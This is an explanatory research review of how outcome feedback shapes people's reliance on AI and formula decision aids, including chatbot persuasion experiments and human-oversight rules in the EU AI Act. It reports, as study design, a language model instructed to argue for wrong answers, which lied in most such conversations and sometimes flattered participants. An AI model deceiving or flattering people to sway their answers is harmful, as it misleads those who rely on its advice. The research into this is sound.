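In most of the experiments so far, participants either knew how accurate the aid was or could find out from the results. People who ask a chatbot for advice often can't tell how accurate it is, because they ask about things they don't know, and bad advice about a diet or a career may take years to show. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues studied this problem in four preregistered experiments with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants learned whether to rely on the model only when the researchers showed them the right answers.

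### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were tricky enough that participants got only about half right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again after each conversation. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

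The model's track record over the first four conversations varied by group. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants with outcome feedback saw the right answer after each conversation, so they learned whether the model had been right. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure of reliance was the share of participants who switched to the model's answer.

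The researchers also measured how far people's confidence moved. They scored confidence from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the model's answer) and halved the change. Someone who goes from 90% confident in their own answer to 50% confident in the model's shifts 70 points, half the distance from −90 to +50. Someone whose confidence in their own answer falls from 90% to 50% shifts 20 points without switching answers.

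| Experiment | Participants | Who received feedback | Model's record | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Everyone | Always, half or never right | One they were unsure about |
| 2 | 128 | Nobody | Always, half or never right | One they were unsure about |
| 3 | 420 | A random half | Always or never right | One they had confidently got right |
| 4 | 386, of whom 263 received advice | Everyone | Always or half right | One they were confident about |

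Only Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Comparing Experiment 1 with Experiment 2 means comparing students who took part at different times and may have differed in other ways.

### How feedback changed reliance

In the first two experiments, these shares of participants switched to the model's answer in the final conversation:

| Model's record | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
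|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Even with feedback, 61% of people followed the model that had never been right, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. This was partly because they had little confidence in their own answers. The researchers assumed that a person with confidence *c* would switch answers by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which is about 40% for someone who is 20% confident. The observed 61% is still significantly higher than that.

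Experiment 3 was a harder test for the model, because it had to talk people out of a correct answer in which they were 95% confident on average. It also included groups who saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", instead of having a conversation. These shares switched to the wrong answer:

| Advice and record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
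| Conversation, never right before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, never right before | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people in conversations were 46 percentage points more likely to follow the model with the good record. Without feedback, they followed the model with the bad record slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .35). If the groups were about equal in size, the data rule out an advantage of more than about 10 points for the good record in the groups without feedback.

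Everyone received wrong advice in that last conversation, so the 67% who followed the model with the perfect record all gave up a correct answer. Feedback made people less likely to be misled by the model that had misled them before, but more likely to be misled by the one that had not. Averaged over the two records, about 44% of people were misled with feedback and 43% without it. It was still reasonable to follow a model with a perfect record. Across the study, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

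### High reliance from the start

People relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved accurate. In Experiment 4, 83% of those who disagreed with the model in the first conversation adopted its answer. After four conversations in which the model was right every time, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. Among people whose model was right only half the time, the share fell from 74% to 55%.

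In Experiment 1, where people saw the right answers, the share who gave in to the model that was never right fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, where people didn't see the right answers, reliance did not change systematically in any group. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than gain it.

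The evidence that people lose trust after seeing errors is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it after seeing successes. The 83% starting point is inflated because the model mostly defended true answers in those first conversations, and true answers were easier to defend. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, a perfect record raised the share from 74% to 90% (p = .04). In Experiment 3, the share of people persuaded by the model with the perfect record was also 29 points higher when they had seen the results than when they had not. A good record can't raise reliance much when people already follow advice 90% of the time, but it can when the advice contradicts something they feel sure about.

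Reliance may also fade when people aren't told the results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid human persuaders, but its persuasiveness declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. The people it tried to persuade were answering a quiz for a reward. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, which may have given their participants less reason to grow suspicious.

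### Hints and human advisers

Conversations changed far more minds than hints did (42% compared with 17% in Experiment 3). But a good record made hints more persuasive too, and the researchers found no clear sign that this effect was larger for conversations. People may therefore have simply learned whether the model's answer was a good or bad clue, without forming a relationship with the model.

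In Experiment 4, some participants received advice from another participant instead of GPT-5. Across all conversations, people agreed in the end with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

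These human advisers were not experts. The researchers assigned them an answer to defend, and about half the time it was the opposite of the one they had chosen. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. A participant might learn that the adviser had been right and still remember that the explanation made no sense. The result doesn't show that people would ignore the record of a doctor or an engineer.

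It also differs from the experiments by Logg and colleagues, who gave people identical advice under different labels. Here the label was always "an advisor", but the advice differed. The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and 94% of the people who talked to it guessed that it was an AI.

### Agreement in place of feedback

People without feedback could have learned something about the adviser from whether it agreed with them. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people judge advisers by this agreement and give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answers. This makes sense if those answers are usually right. Two people who know a subject well will mostly give the same answers, and someone who keeps contradicting them is probably wrong.

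With two possible answers, a person and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated, then

$$\text{agreement} = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

The table applies this to a good adviser (right 80% of the time) and a mediocre one (right 60% of the time).

| Person is right | Good adviser agrees | Mediocre adviser agrees |
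|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 74% | 58% |
| 60% of the time | 56% | 52% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 44% | 48% |

Suppose a recruiter relies too heavily on interviews and is right about only 40 of 100 difficult pairs of candidates. The good adviser agrees with her on 44 pairs, 32 that both get right and 12 that both get wrong. The mediocre adviser agrees with her on 48, so she will prefer it if she judges them by agreement. The problem is worse if an adviser shares her mistakes. A model trained to copy her past decisions would agree with her almost every time but be right only about 40% of the time.

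Agreement would have been a poor guide for the participants in Jones and colleagues' study, too. Only 55% of their most confident answers were right, so a model that was always right would have agreed with 55 of every 100 of them, and one that was always wrong with 45. In the actual conversations, agreement gave no information about the model's accuracy, because the researchers had the model agree with two of each person's first four answers however accurate it was. They acknowledge that this could have prevented people from learning without feedback. Their result therefore shows what happens when people can't use agreement as a substitute for feedback. People elsewhere may do better, or may do worse if agreement misleads them.

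### Testing whether people use agreement

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, varied how often a model agreed with people while holding its accuracy constant. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help and were never told the actual outcomes. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. Three versions of the model agreed with most people's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but every version was right on 70% of them. Everyone then got the same advice on ten cases that people found harder.

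People who had seen the most agreement later switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. This was true both when the model's advice was right and when it was wrong. They also believed their version was more accurate, although all three versions were equally accurate.

In the second experiment, 466 people saw the model's total score, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Reliance now depended on the score, and agreement no longer had a detectable effect of its own. Similarly, in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, stated accuracy had much less influence once people had seen the model's score. Among people who saw a score of 80%, those the model had often disagreed with relied on it slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance.

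Lu and Yin suggest that these people began to doubt themselves, and a simple calculation shows that they had good reason to. Suppose someone disagreed with the model on 10 of 20 cases and learns that it got 16 right. The model made only four errors, so the person was right in at most four of the disagreements. Even if both were right every time they agreed, the person got at most 14 cases right, two fewer than the model. But someone who disagreed with it on only four cases might have got all 20 right. People can therefore learn something about their own accuracy from the aid's total score, provided they remember how often they disagreed with it.

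A third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed and disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about reduced people's reliance only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed with it. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure about most of a task may overlook a model's obvious mistakes. This experiment's evidence is weaker because the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the amount of agreement similar across the groups.

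Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a much smaller effect of agreement. They asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and randomly varied whether participants received outcome feedback and whether the model agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. More agreement made people more confident in their own predictions when they received no feedback, but it barely changed how much they relied on the model later.

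The choice of cases may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Lu and Yin's first experiment varied how often people and the model agreed on cases where people felt sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were right only 45% of the time. In the latter cases, agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Outcome feedback reduced reliance in this experiment. In the group with the least agreement, for example, people who had received feedback later matched the model on 66% of cases, compared with 76% for people who had not. The model may have looked bad to people who saw the results, because on the difficult cases it gave either the participant's answer or the opposite one, so it was right only about half the time.

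### Choosing between advisers

People who can choose their advisers may also choose the ones who agree with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested this in nine experiments with 360 people. Participants received advice from two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which one to consult on each new question.

Some participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, without feedback. Others dated historical events, with or without feedback while they got to know the advisers. The table shows how often they chose the first adviser named in each row.

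| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% (n.s.) | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (n.s.) |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% (n.s.) | 49% (n.s.) | 83% |

Results marked "n.s." do not differ significantly from an even split.

Without feedback, people preferred advisers who agreed with them more. They could pick out the more accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task, perhaps because the advisers' agreement rates differed less in the dates task. People were right about 71% of the time on the dots, so by the agreement formula, the accurate adviser agreed with them 8 percentage points more often than the inaccurate one, or on about five more of the 60 practice questions. They were right only 59% of the time on the dates, so the gap was 4 points, or about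 half a question out of 15.

In the dots task in the last row, the accurate adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time, while the agreeing adviser was right 63% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. People split about evenly between the two, and some always chose the accurate adviser while others always chose the agreeing one. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, had predicted that people would choose the agreeing adviser, as they should if they simply used agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that agreement may look suspicious when people know they are guessing. The agreeing adviser agreed with their guesses as often as with their confident answers.

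Feedback clearly made people more likely to choose the accurate adviser, by 22 points in the first row and 34 in the last. It may also weaken the preference for agreement, but the fall from 63% to 52% could be due to chance (p = .14). These choices show which advice people wanted, but not how closely they followed it.

### From conversations to a formula's number

A language model gives reasons, answers objections and can adapt to the person, whereas a formula gives only a number and perhaps an accuracy figure. When the models argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. People were also more likely to be persuaded if the model had flattered them in its first message, though nobody has tested whether the flattery caused this. High reliance on a persuasive conversation therefore doesn't mean people would rely as much on a formula. The hints, which are much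 more like a formula's output, persuaded fewer than half as many people as the conversations did.

Reasons can also help people notice errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, among people without feedback who disagreed with the model, 81% gave in when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. When people saw only a hint without reasons, they were no more likely to give in to a right answer (25%) than to a wrong one (32%). People who receive only a formula's number can check only that number, so they depend even more on feedback or on agreement with their own judgement. But noticing the false arguments did not make people more wary of the model later. Without feedback, they followed the model that was never right just as readily in the final conversation.

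The hints provide the best evidence of how far the main result applies to ordinary decision aids, but this evidence is suggestive and imprecise. A good record raised reliance on hints by 19 points with feedback and 3 points without it. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for this 16-point difference is roughly −3 to 35 points.

The records were also far more extreme than those of most decision aids. People who see the answers can quickly recognize a model that is wrong four times out of four. But four results can hardly distinguish two ordinary formulas. A formula that is right 70% of the time would get its first four cases all right about 24% of the time, compared with about 13% for one that is right 60% of the time.

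## Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differ in so many ways that no single feature accounts for the differences in their results. In the table, the aid's advantage is the difference in accuracy between the aid and people, in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Task and experiment | Aid's advantage | Chance in the outcomes | Feedback and timing | Measure of reliance | Effect on reliance |
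|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, Thiele and colleagues | Probably small | High (formula explains about 40% of the variation) | Own errors, the formula's or both, after each of 20 decisions | Matching | None detected |
| Honours students, Arkes and colleagues | 4–7 | Rule wrong 30% of the time | Outcome after each of 20 predictions | Matching | Lower |
| Production planning, Davis and Kottemann | Very large | Unclear | Own total beside the rule's | Use of the rule | Higher |
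| Jurors, experiment 1, Sieck and Arkes | About 12 | Equation wrong 26% of the time | Outcome after each of 120 predictions | Consulting, matching | None detected |
| Jurors, experiment 3, Sieck and Arkes | More than 10 | As above | Own confidence and accuracy as totals, with questions, before the equation appeared | Consulting, matching | Higher |
| MBA students, Dietvorst and colleagues | Average error 3.6 percentiles smaller | Very high | Forecasts and results for 15 cases | Delegating | Lower (by about 40 points) |
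| Airline passengers, Dietvorst and colleagues | Average error about half as large | Low | Forecasts and results for 10 cases | Delegating | Lower (by about 14 points) |
| Share prices, Filiz and colleagues | 20 over intuition | Algorithm wrong 30% of the time | Both running totals after each of 40 rounds | Delegating | Rose |
| Second dates, Ahn and colleagues | Unclear | AI wrong about 21% of the time | Outcome after each of 12 predictions | Weight on advice | Higher |
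| Speed daters, Yin and colleagues | Positive for nearly everyone | Model wrong in 20% of the cases shown | Both totals, once, after 20 cases | Switching, matching | Rose |
| Moving dots, experiment 2, Liang and colleagues | 18 on hard trials, −25 on easy ones | Aid wrong 30% of the time | Own totals after every 80 trials | Consulting | None detected overall |
| Faulty products, Wiczorek and Meyer | 9 or −11 | Aid wrong 10% or 30% of the time | Right or wrong, after each case | Matching | Higher |
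| Chatbot advice, experiment 3, Jones and colleagues | Model always or never right, people right about half the time | None | Right answer after each of four conversations | Switching | Higher after a good record, lower after a bad one |

The clearest pattern is that reliance went up in all three experiments that showed people their own total and the aid's. But two of the three are marked "rose", which means everyone in them received feedback, so practice could explain the increase.

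### A visible advantage

Feedback should raise reliance if the aid is much better than its users and they see enough cases to notice. The production task fits this prediction, and so does the hiring experiment by Jackson and colleagues, in which reliance grew over time when the formula was highly accurate.

The tasks are easier to compare if one asks how many cases people would need to see before a tally put the aid ahead for 95 people in 100. In a yes-or-no task, suppose a person and the aid disagree on a share *d* of cases, and the aid is right in a share *s* of those disagreements. Then

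$$\text{average lead per case} = d(2s-1)$$

In the jury task, people without the equation disagreed with it on about 25% of jurors, and it was right in about 75% of those disagreements. Its lead in correct answers therefore grew by an average of 0.125 per juror. After 48 jurors the lead would average 6, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the equation would be ahead for 95% of people.

| Task | Cases needed | Cases shown | Effect |
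|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 16 | 10 | Lower |
| Share prices | 36 | 40 | Rose |
| Jurors, experiment 1 | 48 | 120 | None detected |
| Hiring | 85 candidates | 40 candidates | None detected |
| MBA students | 190 | 15 | Lower |
| Honours students | 200 | 20 | Lower |

These figures are rough. The ones for MBA students and airline passengers are extrapolated from the share of participants who saw the model perform better. The others are based on the assumptions that people guess share prices, override the honours rule for one student in ten, and make hiring predictions that typically differ from the formula's by 10 points in either direction.

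Visibility might explain why reliance fell in the honours and MBA tasks, where few people could have seen how much better the aid was, and why it rose in the share-price task. But it can't explain the airline result. About 90% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't.

The first jury experiment doesn't fit either. Even someone who looked at the equation for only 30% of the 120 practice jurors would have disagreed with it about nine times, and there was a 95% chance that the equation would have been right in most of those cases. But people had to keep count themselves, and they may not have bothered.

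### Single cases or totals

A total does the counting for people, which would explain the results of the production, share-price and honours tasks.

But Ahn and colleagues also showed people single outcomes, and reliance rose in both versions of their experiment. Reliance also rose with case-by-case feedback in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. In the dots task, showing totals had no overall effect, but it reduced requests for advice among students who had practised only on easy trials.

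The dots summaries left out the aid's score, which may be why they failed. People in the third jury experiment also saw only their own total, but they knew how accurate the equation was. Perhaps people need a comparison, and a total is just a convenient way to give one. Yet some participants in the hiring experiment and the 2015 studies saw a comparison for every case, and reliance didn't rise. None of these experiments tested whether the same comparison works better as a total than as a list.

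### Feedback that people have to work through

The strongest evidence that feedback works better when people have to think about it comes from the jury experiments. Reliance did not rise when graphs came with one easy question, but it rose a lot after people answered several questions about a graph from memory. Sieck and Arkes added the memory questions because they expected that thinking about the feedback would help people remember it.

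Such questions may also lead people to look at the equation whether or not they like statistics. In their Experiment 1, people who thought well of statistics looked at the equation much more often (r = .54). In Experiment 2, this correlation was .29 among people who did not have to review their disagreements with the equation and .02 among those who did. However, the gap between .29 and .02 could easily be due to chance (p is about .10).

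Participants in the second-dates experiment only had to look at the outcome, and their reliance still rose, so questions aren't essential. They may matter more when feedback covers only people's own accuracy, because people then have to work out what it implies about the aid.

### Starting too low or too high

Feedback might move people towards the right amount of reliance. Students in the share-price experiment used the algorithm too little at first and later used it more, while people who talked to a chatbot relied on it heavily from the start and less after seeing it make mistakes.

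The honours task is a clear exception. Participants were already using the rule too little, and seeing the outcomes made them use it even less.

The MBA study shows that people can think too highly of an aid and still use it too little. Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts greatly overrated it, yet about a third of them bet on their own forecasts. Seeing the model's record made people's opinion of it more accurate but their choices worse. Feedback would help here only if it also lowered people's opinion of their own forecasts enough to change their choice.

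### How researchers measured reliance

The hiring and MBA results may differ partly because the hiring experiment measured matching and the MBA experiment measured delegation. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because delegation fell in the MBA task and rose in the share-price task. In the third jury experiment, consulting and matching rose together.

How often people consult an aid can still be a misleading measure of how much they rely on it. One jury participant reported often using the equation to check their intuition, but going with their gut when the two differed. This person would count as a frequent user even though the equation never changed their answer.

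Whether an experiment finds a difference can also depend on the scale used. In the chatbot experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether a good record mattered more in conversations than with one-line hints. Among people who received feedback, a good record raised the share who switched to the model's answer by 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 points with hints. But they compared the odds of switching, which rose about eightfold in conversations and fivefold with hints, and found no significant difference (p = .57). When they compared how far people's confidence moved, the effect of a good record was 37 points in conversations and 18 with hints, a difference that was just significant (p = .049).

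### Seventy-four studies of people working with AI

A larger set of studies might average out some of these differences. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Only ten had conditions with outcome feedback, and none assigned only some participants to receive it. A typical study had 30 trials in a single session.

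Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which compares people working with an AI with whichever of the two does better alone, and expressed it in standard deviations. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 80% and the two together 78%, the AI has raised the person's accuracy by 8 percentage points, but synergy is negative. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

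| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Each figure is the median of its own distribution, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give exactly the difference shown. Feedback made no clear difference when people received no explanations.

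The evidence in the top row is weak, because the data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. Berger and colleagues put the probability that the difference is positive at 84%. That is lower than the interval suggests, probably because the interval, unlike the 84%, was calculated by assuming that feedback has some effect. For studies with explanations, the data are 21 times as likely if feedback matters, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and they came from at most four studies.

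All of these comparisons are correlational because they compare different studies, which also differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants. Synergy tended to be positive when people alone outperformed the AI alone, so feedback could appear to help if the studies that provided it used weaker AI systems. Berger and colleagues added the features from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and the association between feedback and synergy stayed positive in all 12 versions. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the association, but a combination of them or something nobody recorded still could.

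Synergy and reliance are also different measures. Someone who always follows a better AI has a synergy of zero, and the best possible use of the honours rule would score no higher. Positive synergy requires people to know when to override the AI. The reanalysis is therefore more informative about tasks like the dots, where people and the aid are good at different cases, than about tasks where people should always follow the formula.

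### Whether people could have learned the right answer

People can learn from feedback only what the cases they see reveal. Berger and colleagues draw on a distinction by Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) between kind and wicked learning environments. An environment is kind when the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they later apply it, and wicked when it doesn't. A manager who sees how her hires perform, but never how the applicants she rejected would have performed, is learning in a wicked environment.

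Jones and colleagues deliberately created a wicked environment. Their model was right in four conversations and then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, so people who had learned to trust it were more likely to be misled. The practice stocks in Tse and colleagues' experiment also misled students, by making the bad algorithm look almost twice as accurate as it was.

Outcomes in a kind environment can still depend heavily on chance. The honours students that people learned from were like the ones they later judged, but 20 students were too few to show that overriding the rule was a mistake. In the share-price game the algorithm failed just as often, but people had 40 rounds and a running comparison. Knowing whether an environment is kind helps identify misleading feedback, but it doesn't by itself predict whether reliance will rise or fall.

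Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic problem in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score their choices, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth.

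Suppose an AI predicts whether flights will be late, and is right 80% of the time for both late and punctual flights. It predicts that a particular flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the chance that this one will be is 80%. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 31\%$$

In the second case, a sensible person would bet against the AI's prediction. A participant who knows only the 80% figure can't tell which case applies, so the researcher can't call either choice a mistake.

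Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Their definition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Only seven used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers. Ahn and colleagues' experiment has this last problem, because they paid participants according to squared error but mainly analysed absolute error.

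By this standard, the students in the share-price game were wrong to use the algorithm so little, because they had all the information they needed. The honours task is less clear. Participants knew that the rule was right 70% of the time, but didn't know that the grades contained no other useful information. Those who looked for exceptions to it were wrong about the task, but not necessarily irrational.

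This criticism doesn't remove the disagreement between the experiments. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can still show that something changed people's behaviour, but it can show that the change was for the worse only if people had the means to recognise the better decision.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The way to separate the five explanations is to vary the features independently in a single task. Researchers could ask people to choose the better of two job applicants, 140 times, with help from a formula that is right 75% of the time. They would randomly vary four things:

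| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| People's own accuracy | About 70%, with detailed information on the applicants, or about 55%, with vague information |
| Feedback during practice | None, both results after each pair, or both totals at the end |
| Questions after practice | About the feedback, or equally demanding questions about something else |
| Description of the formula | Its true accuracy, or only that it uses past data |

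Researchers could vary the formula's advantage over people from 5 to 20 points by changing the information people see. The formula would stay the same, so it would fail equally often for everyone. People without feedback would answer only the unrelated questions. The researchers would tell everyone how their pay is scored and use the same score to analyse the answers. They could judge whether people chose badly only in the groups that knew the formula's accuracy.

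Forty practice pairs would be reasonable. If people's errors are unrelated to the formula's, the formula would outscore about 96% of people with vague information and 65% of those with detailed information. The practice and test pairs should come from the same pool so that the practice isn't misleading.

The test would then measure each participant's reliance in three ways. For 60 pairs, people would give a first answer, see the formula's choice and give a final answer. For the next 20, they would have to click to see its choice. Before the last 20, they would decide whether to let the formula make all 20 choices.

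Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If a visible advantage matters most, feedback will raise reliance mainly among people with vague information.
- If totals matter, people who see totals will rely on the formula more than people who see the same results pair by pair.
- If people have to work through feedback, it will have a larger effect when the questions are about it.
- If feedback works by correcting people's expectations of the formula, it will do little for those who already know its accuracy.
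- If the measure explains the disagreement, the same feedback will have different effects on matching, consulting and delegating in the same people.

Some of these predictions are that feedback will have no effect, and a p value above .05 wouldn't be enough to support them. The researchers would need to decide beforehand on the smallest change that matters, such as 5 percentage points. They would then run an equivalence test to see whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of that size. The data do so if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. An interval from −2 to 4 would support the claim of no meaningful effect, while one from −4 to 6 would be inconclusive.

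Of the two experiments with "none detected" for outcomes or errors in the first table, only the hiring experiment would pass this test. Its approximate 95% interval for own-accuracy feedback ran from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3, although matching was a poor measure of reliance there. In the first jury experiment, the interval for consulting ran from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7.

The number of participants an experiment needs depends heavily on the measure. In the second jury experiment, the standard deviation between people was roughly 12 points for matching but about 40 for consulting. If the true effect were zero, a comparison of two groups would need about 125 people per group for matching and 1,400 for consulting to have a 90% chance of confirming that the effect is smaller than 5 points.

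Testing whether feedback works differently when the formula's advantage is larger takes about four times as many people in total, or 1,000 for matching. An experiment with 1,500 people, 500 for each of the three kinds of feedback, would be large enough for that. It could also rule out overall effects larger than about 8 points on consulting and about 10 points on delegation, but not smaller ones.

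## Feedback for people who oversee automated recommendations

In many of the experiments so far, people learned the right answer soon after each decision or saw a total at the end of the session. People who review automated recommendations at work rarely get this feedback. A recruiter checking a system's shortlist, for example, has to accept the sound recommendations and reject the bad ones, often without ever learning which were which.

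A reviewer who overturns more sound recommendations than bad ones makes fewer correct decisions than one who approves everything. That reviewer may still be worth having if approving a bad recommendation does much more harm than overturning a sound one. The organisation can judge this only if it knows how often the reviewer makes each mistake.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

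According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The amended *Article 113* confirms that the first date covers the parts of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, performance evaluation and dismissal among the Annex III uses, and gives their original start date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation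 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

Some hiring systems may escape these duties for much longer. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system already on the market before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. Soares (2026) quoted her in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while legislators were still debating the delay.

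Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and neither article mentions telling overseers how their decisions turned out. A reviewer could therefore have full authority to override a system but no way to learn whether the overrides were right.

### Results that arrive late or never

An employer may wait a year to find out how good a new employee is. By then the reviewer may have forgotten why they overrode the system's recommendation, and the developer may have changed the system. The employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. This delayed and missing feedback makes hiring a "wicked" learning environment.

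A decision can also change the outcome. A child protection worker may send help to a family because a system rated the risk to a child as high. If the help prevents the harm, the rating looks like a false alarm.

A simple example shows how badly the visible results can mislead a reviewer. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 jobs, and a formula recommends 50 of them:

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
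|---|---|---|
| Formula recommends hiring | 30 | 20 |
| Formula recommends rejecting | 30 | 120 |

Suppose a hiring formula is right about 150 of 200 applicants, or 75%. A reviewer who follows it sees results only for the 50 people hired. Thirty of them do well, so the formula appears to be right 60% of the time. This understates its accuracy because the reviewer sees 20 of its 50 errors but only 30 of its 150 correct recommendations.

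The reviewer can't fix this by assuming that the formula is always somewhat better than it looks. Suppose the job were easier, so that 90 of the 150 rejected applicants would have done well and 60 badly. The reviewer would still see 30 good employees and 20 poor ones, but the formula would be right about only 90 of the 200 applicants (30 + 60), or 45%. It would also be no better than hiring at random, because 120 of the 200 applicants would do well, which is the same 60% success rate as among those hired.

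Overrides make the feedback more misleading. In the first case, suppose the reviewer rejects ten recommended applicants after disappointing interviews and hires ten others instead. If the interviews reveal nothing useful, six of the ten rejected applicants would have done well, compared with two of the ten hired. The reviewer never sees the six good employees they lost. They could notice that only two of their own choices did well, but they may put extra effort into training people they picked themselves. If the training turns four of the eight poor performers into good ones, six of the ten do well. This matches the 60% success rate among the formula's hires, so the reviewer concludes that their own judgement is just as good.

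The employer could get some of the missing results by hiring 20 of the rejected applicants at random. About four of them would do well if the formula is useful, and about 12 if it is worthless. But if the formula is useful, the employer would end up with about eight fewer good employees. A court that released defendants at random for the same purpose would put people at risk.

### Price recommendations at Zara

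Managers at the fashion retailer Zara can see each week's sales, so they get results much faster than recruiters do, but they can't see what a different price would have earned. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how these managers responded to a system that recommends prices for clearance sales.

Zara's system for recommending clearance prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. Zara let managers override the system but paid them in proportion to revenue, and expected them to follow its recommendations. In the winter sales of 2010, managers of countries where Zara owns the shops adopted only 61.0% of the recommended prices, and franchise managers adopted 46.4%. When managers departed from the recommendations, they often cut a price that the system had recommended leaving alone. Their long-standing rule of thumb was to cut a price whenever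 stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and their screens still prominently displayed stock and speed of sales.

In summer 2011, Zara changed the screens to show managers their revenue so far for each product group, as a percentage of what the original stock would have brought in at regular prices. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own percentage from the same week a year earlier.

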